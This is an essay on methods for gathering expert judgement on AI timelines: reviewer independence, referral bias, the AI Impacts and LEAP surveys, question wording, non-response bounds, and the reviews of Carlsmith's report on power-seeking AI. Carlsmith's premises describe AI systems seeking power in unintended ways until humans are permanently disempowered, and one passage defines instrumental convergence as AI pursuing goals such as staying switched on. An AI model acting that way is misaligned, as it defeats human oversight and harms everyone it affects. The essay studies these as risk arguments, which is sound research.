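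Economists study how output changes when machines take over part of the work, and how one slow task can hold up the rest. They can also supply a useful base rate. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth, points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. But economists have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do, and they disagree widely about its effects. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with people who find growth above 30% a year plausible.

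Much of this disagreement comes from modelling choices. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that slow progress on the tasks only humans can do will not hold back the rest. Without that assumption, each additional AI worker adds less and growth trails off. A forecaster can ask an economist which assumption better fits AI research, and should ask more than one.

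Specialists in chips and energy know how long it takes to build a factory or connect a data centre to the grid, but not how much computing power transformative AI will need. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reworks Cotra's model with slightly slower hardware progress than she assumed. His median for when someone could afford to train transformative AI was still 2036, compared with her 2052, largely because he thought that algorithms were improving about twice as fast and that the AI would need less computation. A chip engineer could have confirmed his hardware figure but told him little about algorithmic progress or how much computation the AI would need.

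Superforecasters are good at finding base rates and at turning vague claims into ones that can be checked against events. They are most useful on general questions, such as how often a trend like the one in the forecast lasts another five years. Their skill may not carry over to events without close precedents, and they have little access to evidence inside AI companies.

Public sceptics have often spent years looking for flaws that a forecaster's colleagues would miss. Many don't give probabilities, so it is usually better to ask them for an objection than for a number. Having a reputation to protect makes it harder for well-known sceptics to change their minds, but the same is true of well-known believers.

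### Who reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports

In 2022 Simon and Vasco audited Karnofsky's AI forecast for a contest run by Training for Good, an effective altruist training organisation. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the people who had reviewed the reports behind the forecast, with their positions as of mid-2022. Simon and Vasco looked at whether these reviewers were qualified and judged them credible. They did not analyse the reviews or consider how much the reviewers had in common with the people they were reviewing, though their list can help readers judge this.

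Six named reviewers and one anonymous reviewer assessed bio anchors. Rohin Shah worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, and Sam Bowman was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. Jennifer Lin worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with close links to effective altruism. Hobbhahn had received money for AI safety research from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, among the recipients of about $14.5 million in grants in April 2022. The audit shows no comparable tie for Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. At least five of the seven therefore had links to AI safety work or its funders.

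Some reviewers disagreed with Cotra despite these links. Hobbhahn wanted earlier dates, while Lin questioned in *A review of the bio anchors report* whether the AI designs of 2022 could scale to AGI. The list's weakness is that most people on it had already decided the subject deserved their time. Roodman, who wrote a later review, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, had worked alongside Cotra at Open Philanthropy.

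The audit lists twelve names for the semi-informative priors report, most of them economists, but it appears to have merged the lists from two of Davidson's reports. Davidson thanks four people for reviewing the full semi-informative priors report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joe Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson. Most of the other economists in the audit, including Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl, commented on his later report about growth, which Benjamin Jones also reviewed. The four reviewers are still a more independent group than the bio anchors reviewers. Ben Garfinkel, Carl Shulman and Philip Trammell reviewed drafts of both of Davidson's reports, so adding his two lists together would count them twice.

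A reviewer's affiliation also needs a date. Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) came out a year and a half before the audit that recorded his affiliation. The delay did no harm in his case, but people in this field change jobs often. The profile *Roger Grosse*, from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, now lists Anthropic as well as Toronto. Someone who looked him up today might think a company employee had reviewed bio anchors, but anyone relying on the audit would take him for an academic with no ties. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by writing down each reviewer's employer and funders on the day that person agrees to take part.

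Simon and Vasco also noticed that six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary table came from Open Philanthropy. They asked whether he might have missed Chinese research on timelines because of the language barrier, but left the question open. Someone who follows the Chinese literature could at least have said whether there was anything important to translate, which more English-speaking reviewers could not have done, however independent they were.

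### How referrals narrow the list

Most people look for reviewers by asking people they know for names. Suppose that insiders recommend another insider 80% of the time, and outsiders recommend an insider 10% of the time. If the forecaster starts with an insider, the first person recommended has an 80% chance of being an insider, the second 66%, and the third 56%. As the chain grows, the chance falls towards one in three, which is still far too high if insiders make up, say, a twentieth of the people who could usefully comment.

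Zershaaneh Qureshi had a similar problem when collecting individual predictions for a review of AI timelines. Qureshi first looked for recent predictions from well-known people, but many had never made one. The predictions Qureshi found leaned heavily towards short timelines. Qureshi was new to AI safety at the time, and suspected that newcomers hear first about the people who are most worried. To compensate, Qureshi searched for sceptics and added Hanson, who was especially useful because he had given rough numbers.

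Adding Hanson showed readers a wider range of opinion. But the share of sceptics then depended on how many Qureshi chose to add, so an average of the sample would mean little. Qureshi also did not treat the predictions as equally good evidence. Hanson is also the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, and rationalists sometimes recommend him to one another as a critic. If every project asks the same familiar dissenter, readers may mistake one person's opinion for a broad outside view.

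Letting a funder's staff suggest the names creates a further problem, because many of the researchers they know best depend on the funder for money. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the sort of view that would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. Shah, one of the bio anchors reviewers, replied that staff worked hard to avoid this kind of influence. When he was at a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, someone from the organisation refused to tell him their opinion on a question, so that grantees would not adapt their views to it. He accepted that some researchers may have conformed anyway, and that parts of the community deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, though he attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

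Both men were relying on memory, and both may be right about the staff they dealt with. But even staff who keep all their opinions private will recommend people from the same set of contacts. A forecaster can reach beyond those contacts by finding some reviewers through conference programmes, textbooks and professional bodies, and by asking each person to name someone who would disagree with them.

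### Payment, conflicts and refusals

Outsiders have little reason to spend days reviewing a forecast if their own field will not reward them for it. If the work is unpaid, most who accept will already care about the subject. The Unjournal, a non-profit that organises evaluations of research, pays its evaluators. A flat fee, agreed in advance and due whatever the reviewer concludes, avoids rewarding agreement. A grant-maker will find it harder to avoid this, because a reviewer may care more about a future grant than about the fee.

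Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would rule out many of the best-informed people, including every employee of an AI company. Disclosing the conflicts and limiting how many reviewers have them is more practical.

Refusals matter because the people who refuse often differ from those who accept, as in surveys. The forecaster can recover some of the missing feedback by asking everyone who declines whether the claim seems too high, too low, about right or not worth estimating, which takes only a few seconds to answer.

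Some people are never asked for feedback, including researchers who publish mainly in other languages, people who considered working on AI safety and left unconvinced, and engineers who never post their opinions online. They won't appear in a log of refusals, so the forecaster has to look for gaps by comparing the list of reviewers with the list of questions.

### An example with twelve reviewers

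Suppose a forecaster claims there is a 50% chance that AI research is automated by 2031. The forecaster first decides what this means, for example that before the end of 2031 at least one leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecaster then splits the claim into four questions and chooses three reviewers for each.

| Question | Reviewers |
|---|---|
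| Will AI be able to do every part of the research, including choosing what to study? | A researcher at an AI company, a university machine learning researcher, a public sceptic of current methods |
| Will good results on tests carry over to real projects? | An economist who studies automation, the head of a research laboratory outside AI, a researcher who measures AI abilities |
| Will there be enough chips and electricity? | A chip engineer, a power grid planner, an analyst who reads Chinese sources |
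| Will anything else delay it, such as regulation, war or a recession? | Two superforecasters, a historian of technology |

If a claim forecast at 50% needs favourable answers to all four questions, and each is equally likely given favourable answers to the ones before it, each must have a probability of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If a reviewer persuades the forecaster to lower one of these to 60%, the whole forecast falls to about 36%.

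At least eight of the twelve should have no community ties. Here a tie means having worked for, taken money from or regularly written for an effective altruist, rationalist or alignment organisation in the past five years. Having four insiders instead of twelve loses little, because if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the illustrative figure used earlier, twelve insiders are worth about 1.6 independent opinions and four are worth about 1.4.

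At least two reviewers should have argued publicly that such dates are too early, preferably for different reasons. One might doubt that current methods can produce original ideas, and the other might expect slow experiments to delay progress. It also helps to include someone who thinks 50% is too low. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, events have mostly vindicated Cotra's assumptions against her critics at the time, but her headline date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. If all her reviewers had expected later dates, they would have pushed her further from current opinion.

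The forecaster logs every invitation, with the date, how they found the person, the question it concerned, any ties, the fee and the reply. Suppose the forecaster invites 34 people to get the twelve reviewers. Four of the five insiders accept, compared with eight of the 29 outsiders, and seven of the outsiders who decline call the claim too silly to discuss. If the twelve reviewers give an average probability of 40% and those seven would each have said 5%, the average of all nineteen would be 27%. The forecaster should not add invented answers to the forecast, but readers need to know how many people refused and why, because the refusals could shift the average this much.

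Before sending the first invitation, the forecaster should decide when to stop recruiting. One workable rule is to stop once twelve people have agreed and the panel meets both minimums, or after 40 invitations if that comes first. The forecaster reports any unfilled places instead of filling them with willing colleagues. If any of the last three reviews raises a serious objection that nobody else had mentioned, the forecaster recruits another reviewer for that question, up to a limit of sixteen reviewers in total. The decision to stop or continue must not depend on whether reviewers agree with the forecast, since someone who keeps recruiting until the average looks right will eventually find enough support.

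## Surveys and standing panels of researchers

Twelve well-chosen reviewers may find the weak step in a forecast, but to learn how common their opinions are among the thousands of people who work on AI, a forecaster has to put the same question to many of those people. The forecaster then has to decide who is eligible, how to combine the answers, what to assume about everyone who does not reply, and how to word the question, since wording alone can move the resulting date by decades.

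### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. Researchers are eligible if they recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two waves covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The survey added four more venues from 2023. AI Impacts invites every author whose address it can find, so invitations don't depend on personal connections.

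| Wave | Venues | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first wave's results. The latest wave's results appeared only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that wave and later removed about 470 respondents it had invited by mistake.

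AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the group tries to attract people who don't already care about AI risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The group offered respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Reminders matter a great deal. In 2022, the versions of the invitation it tried first got replies from 8–9% of people, about half the final rate.

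AI Impacts, which has ties to the AI safety community, wrote the survey questions, but most respondents came from outside that community. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample.

Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less at these venues than they used to, and AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented in the frame. Other projects reach such people through personal contacts, which brings back the problem of referrals. SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google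 DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own network. It acknowledges that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved five years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved eighteen years earlier. Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. The response rate fell by a third. If the people who stopped answering were mostly those who expect slow progress, some of the shift reflects who replied rather than changed opinions. The answers were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published the results, so they predate most of the evidence behind insiders' 2026 forecasts.

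The largest shift, from 2059 to 2047, is also hard to attribute to one cause, because AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six between those waves and ChatGPT came out in the same period. Comparing only the NeurIPS and ICML authors in both waves would help separate the two causes.

### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts calls the ability to do every task "high-level machine intelligence" and the ability to do every occupation "full automation of labour". The gap between their forecast dates was even wider in the 2023 wave than in the latest one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put high-level machine intelligence at 2047 and full automation at 2116, 69 years later, although consistent answers would have put full automation no later than 2047.

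AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Differences other than the definitions may explain part of it. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations follows several about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may make respondents more cautious by reminding them of work that looks hard to automate.

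The occupation date has also been unstable. It moved more than twenty years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, so it is weak evidence about any particular decade. Averaging it with the task date would not help, since the 2023 midpoint is about 2081, a date neither group gave. A forecaster would do better to use the question whose definition is closest to their own target and report the other result beside it.

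Asking for years also gives earlier dates than asking for probabilities. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). It asks the others how likely the event is by each of a set of dates (the fixed-years format). A consistent person who names 2050 as the 50% year would also give a 50% chance by 2050. Yet in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* the combined forecast was 29 years among respondents asked for years and 46 among those asked for probabilities.

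The published date for 2022 was 37 years away, roughly halfway between the results from the two question formats, so it depends on how many people got each format as well as on what they believe. The two results are 17 years apart, more than three times the shift between the last two waves. Anyone who used one format in one survey and the other in the next could therefore easily mistake a change of wording for a change of opinion. A new survey should give each format to a random half of the sample, publish both results, and keep the same split in later waves.

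Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts knows of no other study with this result and doubts that it would hold up widely. The result is still a reason to test a question's wording before relying on an answer such as a 1% chance of transformative AI next year.

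### One curve from many answers

A respondent who names three years, or gives three probabilities, has supplied three points on a curve. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the group fills in the rest. It fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, to each person's points. It then averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the event happens within t years,

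combined probability within t years = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers have medians of 10, 20 and 100 years from now, and each one's curve has the simplest gamma shape, Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/mᵢ), where mᵢ is that person's median. The combined curve reaches 50% after about 23 years. Taking the middle of the three medians would give 20 years, and averaging them would give 43. The combined curve is also very wide, reaching 10% after about 3 years and 90% only after about 175, because it preserves the disagreement between the researchers.

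In 2016, the median answer among respondents who named years was 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, while the combined curve reached 50% at about 120 years. Part of that difference may come from the question wording, since the curve also includes respondents who gave probabilities.

Even specialists can misread these curves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by the researcher Severin Field, describes AI Impacts' 2016 results as if the median expert had answered 2061 and 10% of experts had answered 2026. The combined curve puts about a 10% chance on the mid-2020s, which could happen even if no respondent named 2026 as their median. Forecasters who publish a combined curve should therefore also show some of the individual curves. AI Impacts has released a reanalysis of the 2023 wave with open-source code, so readers can try other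 ways of combining the answers.

### A survey about methods

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that people often cite against short timelines. Most of its 475 respondents were academics. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

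The question contains no date, so a respondent who thinks scaling will fail may still expect a new idea to succeed soon, while one who thinks it will work may expect it to take fifty years. Suppose a respondent gives current approaches a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if they fail, gives something else a 45% chance of producing it by then. This respondent would be among the 76%, but their overall chance of AGI by 2040 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or just over 50%.

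"Current approaches" also has no fixed meaning. One researcher might count any large neural network, while another might exclude models that learn to reason through trial and error, and by now both might include methods that did not exist when the panel asked. The result is still a serious objection from a largely academic group to the claim that larger versions of existing systems will be enough, but it has little bearing on the date for a forecaster who expects new ideas along the way. The answers would have been far more useful to both kinds of forecaster if the panel had also asked each respondent for two dates, one if scaling works and one if it doesn't.

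### Familiarity and concern

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree so much about the danger of AI. He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, what objections they had to it, and how they reacted to its arguments. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

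If a survey finds that experts who are familiar with AI safety terms worry more, insiders may conclude that other experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. That could be true, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety, and a survey taken at one moment can't tell the two explanations apart. The same problem arises with philosophers of religion, whose expertise and belief go together for more than one reason. Also, someone who doesn't know a term may still have considered the idea behind it.

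The connection appears weaker in AI Impacts' larger sample. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it more gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The two surveys measured different things, though, since a person can think about the future of AI for years without coming across AI safety terms.

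The forecaster could test whether the arguments change minds by giving a random half of the respondents a one-page explanation of, say, how AI might automate AI research, and the other half a page on something unrelated. If the first group predicted earlier dates, the explanation would be the likely cause. A fair version would add a third group that reads the best argument for expecting slow progress, since any well-written page may move people a little.

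### LEAP, the monthly panel

AI Impacts sends out new invitations for each survey, so its trends reflect both changes of opinion and changes in who responded. Surveying a standing panel means asking the same people each time, which makes it easier to see who has changed their mind. LEAP surveys such a panel every month, and its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists.

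The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies did.

A median doesn't show how much experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. A forecaster should be more interested in those two groups than in the median. LEAP panellists also write down their reasons, so the forecaster can compare the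 two groups' reasons and look for the main source of disagreement. For example, one group may be thinking about proof-checking software, and the other about how few people work on these problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 timeline results came from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To find the experts' unconditional median, a forecaster needs the year when their conditional cumulative probability curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That year can't be calculated from the medians alone, so a survey that uses such a question needs to collect the whole curve.

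If the panellists decide later, by agreement, whether AGI has arrived, nobody has to write a complete test for it now. But the answer then depends partly on who is on the panel at that point and how willing they are to call something AGI. Some people might expect the technology by 2045 but not expect the panel to agree until 2055.

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' date of 2042 for every task, even though LEAP's target looks easier because it covers mainly non-physical occupations. It is also far earlier than AI Impacts' date of 2098 for every occupation. The surveys differ in date, participants, conditions and wording, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the gap. It does show that someone could easily find a "survey of experts" to support almost any median this century.

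Standing panels also change the people on them. Someone who has made forecasts about AI every month for two years has probably thought about it far more than a colleague who hasn't, and members who find the exercise pointless are likely to leave. Asking a fresh random sample of non-members a few of the same questions each year would show how much the panel has come to differ from the people it is supposed to represent. The great advantage of a standing panel is that many of its questions resolve soon enough to check the answers.

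### The people who do not answer

In 2023 about 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the results may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that its response rate was normal or even high. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, which would predict only about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people, and another large survey of AI researchers that got replies from 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased, and without assumptions about the people who did not reply, this one cannot show what most of the contacted researchers think.

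Suppose a forecaster asks 1,000 researchers whether they think current methods are unlikely to produce AGI. Only 200 answer, and 152 of them, or 76%, say yes. If all 800 silent researchers would have said no, the share in the whole population is 152 out of 1,000, or about 15%. If all 800 would have said yes, it is 952 out of 1,000, or about 95%. In general, with response rate r and share s among those who answer,

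lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible values is always 1 − r, the share of people who didn't respond. Sending the question to ten times as many researchers would not narrow it if the response rate stayed at 20%. The usual margin of error, about 6 percentage points either way for 200 answers, accounts only for chance in who was sampled. A median date is even less certain, because when fewer than half the people respond, the true median could be any year, depending on how the others would have answered.

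Nobody believes the extreme cases, so a more useful approach is to ask how different the silent people would have to be to change the conclusion. Paul Christiano did this in a discussion of AI Impacts' results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similarly bad outcome. He considered what would follow if researchers who were worried about risk had been three times as likely to answer as those who were not. If k is that ratio,

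true share = s ÷ [s + k × (1 − s)]

With s at 40% and k at 3, the true share is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. Even after this large correction, nearly one researcher in five would have this concern. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, the same ratio would reduce 76% to 51%, still a bare majority. A forecaster who reports this threshold lets readers judge whether a threefold difference is believable.

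AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that k is not far from 1 for its questions about risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the end, so few left because of the questions. Even if the least concerned people had left or skipped a question, the median estimate of the chance of extinction would stay at 5%. Removing everyone who had thought even moderately about the social impacts of AI didn't change that median either, which is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the result.

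Surveys about AI progress may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which could bias the dates they collect. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" doesn't mention risk, but someone who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly may still ignore it. Comparing the dates given by respondents who had and hadn't thought much about the subject would be a partial check, since it would miss sceptics who never opened the email.

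### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to go back to a random sample of the people who did not answer and try much harder. Suppose the forecaster picks 100 of the 800 silent researchers, offers each of them $200 and asks only the one question. Seventy reply, and 28 of those, or 40%, say yes. If they are typical of the silent researchers, the estimate for the whole population is

0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 40% = 47%

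An apparent three-to-one majority has become an even split. Thirty of the hundred still have not answered, but the worst-case range has narrowed from 15–95% to about 38–62%. Luck in choosing the hundred adds roughly 8 points of uncertainty in either direction. AI Impacts has suggested a version of this for its own survey, paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

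Asking people why they refuse takes less effort but is much less informative. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain their reasons, and only twelve out of many thousands did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Even "no time" is hard to interpret, since the same person might have found fifteen minutes for a subject that worried them.

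A forecaster who has saved the reply dates can compare early and late answers without collecting more data. If 80% of the people who replied to the first invitation said yes, but only 72% of those who needed reminders did, the researchers who never replied may be even less likely to agree. If they are assumed to resemble the late group, the overall figure is about 73%. That assumption would have been badly wrong in the example, where the follow-up found only 40%. A large difference between early and late answers suggests bias, but a small difference is only weak evidence that there is none.

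The forecaster can also use public information to compare respondents with everyone on the original list, as AI Impacts did in 2023. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, and people who had done their first degree in Asia at about 84%. The second group expected human-level AI sooner than others did, so weighting them by their share of the original list would move the combined date earlier, not later as critics of the survey would expect. This kind of weighting corrects only for traits that the forecaster can look up, so it can't correct for differences in scepticism about AI.

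A shorter survey is easier to take part in. AI Impacts keeps its survey to about 15 minutes by showing most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. A forecaster who needs only a date could ask three questions and hope for a higher response rate.

With a fixed budget, it is often better to invite fewer people and work harder to get each one to respond. AI Impacts spent around $100,000 on payments in 2023. Suppose a forecaster chose 400 authors at random from the same list and paid $200 to each one who answered. If 60% did, the payments would come to $48,000. The 240 answers would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the range of uncertainty from non-response would be 40 points wide instead of 85. The forecaster could no longer compare small groups, such as authors from different countries, but would know much more about the average author.

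### When another method is better

A large survey works best when many people have relevant knowledge and the forecaster wants to know how their opinions are distributed, but it works badly when only a few people have seen the evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly to themselves. If those 17 are right, each new survey of conference authors will reach people who know less about the most capable systems.

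Interviews are also better when the forecaster doesn't yet know what to ask. The 25 researchers largely agreed that AI agents would improve at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but their predictions diverged after that point. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they proposed different remedies, and some thought that certain remedies would make things worse. A questionnaire that asked only for the year of AGI would have shown that their dates differed, but not where their predictions began to diverge. A forecaster who found that point through interviews could then write a survey question about it to learn how common each view is.

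Other questions have answers that somebody can look up. If a forecast depends on whether a particular data centre will have a grid connection by 2028, calling the engineer handling the application is more useful than taking the median guess of 2,000 machine learning researchers.

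## Commissioned reviews, prize contests and public criticism

Written criticism takes more effort to get than a survey answer, but it can show which step of an argument someone rejects and why. The critic needs a definite argument to respond to. Karnofsky's early conversations with AI researchers and economists produced little because he and his colleagues stated their case too vaguely. They had also picked up most of the ideas from other people and had not checked many of the factual claims.

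Open Philanthropy wrote its reports first and commissioned reviews afterwards. When it studied the computing power of the brain, it had no process for publishing reviews, so it released notes from more than 20 conversations with experts instead. It published the reviews of later reports.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

The most useful example to copy is the review of Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Although the report is mainly about risk, its first premise is a timeline forecast. Carlsmith split his argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

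1. **Timelines:** by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them.
2. **Incentives:** people will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, and will still look attractive to use.
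4. **High-impact failures:** some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** the failures will grow until nearly all humans permanently lose power.
6. **Catastrophe:** this loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve reviews, some with Carlsmith's replies, and includes a table of everyone's probabilities and main objections. The reviewers answered a common questionnaire, so readers can compare their answers premise by premise. Ten reviewers signed their names, and the other two appear only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

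The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The median was about 3%, close to Carlsmith's own 5%.

Reviewers with the same overall estimate can disagree about the separate premises. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance to the timelines premise, that the technology would arrive by 2070, but thought such systems could well cause a disaster if they came. The engineer gave that premise 90% and expected people to notice and correct problems before they became serious. If both became certain of the timelines premise and changed nothing else, multiplying their remaining premises would give about 17% for Wallace and 2.5% for the engineer. News of faster AI progress should therefore worry Wallace far more.

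One reader was surprised that the list of reviewers included so few mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith explained that he had invited some reviewers because they disagreed with him, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He had not made it a priority to learn how machine learning researchers would react. The reviewers he chose were better suited to testing the argument's logic than its assumptions about how people train AI.

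### What 21 superforecasters added

Two years later, Carlsmith added reviews from 21 superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for this work and separate forecasts about AGI, or $11,000 per reviewer, including the company's own costs. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and updated their answers. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their latest forecasts in May 2023.

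| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They disagreed most about the last three, which multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and only 0.5% for the superforecasters, mainly because the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that failures would grow until humans lost power for good. Another report on timelines would do little to settle this disagreement. Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' overall figure.

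Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures can differ even if every reviewer multiplies correctly. Suppose three reviewers judge two premises. One says 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% for both. Their overall figures are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and these multiply to only 1%. The superforecasters' questionnaire also included a new question on whether multiplying the premises gave a different answer from estimating the whole risk directly. This concerned the Multiple Stage Fallacy, which Soares and Kokotajlo had raised in their earlier reviews.

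Even a careful questionnaire leaves ambiguities. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", part of the definition of the systems in the first premise, could mean two different things. For another, the spreadsheet had entries of 0.01% where the written review gave a different answer or none. Carlsmith found these problems by reading the reviews alongside the spreadsheet, and published a note on how he corrected them.

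### One panel, two dates

The same superforecasters gave an 80% chance to the timelines premise but a 40% chance to AGI by 2070. These forecasts can be consistent because the definitions differ. If anything that counts as AGI would also satisfy the timelines premise, the figures imply a 40% chance that the systems Carlsmith described become possible by 2070 but AGI does not arrive. Carlsmith was unsure whether the definitions differed enough to explain such a large gap.

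A writer could quote whichever figure suits their case, and the same is true of the group's risk estimates. The group gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 when it worked through Carlsmith's six steps, but a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. A forecaster who commissions reviews should ask reviewers about at least two definitions of the target and, if the answers are far apart, to explain the difference.

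### Paying for a changed mind

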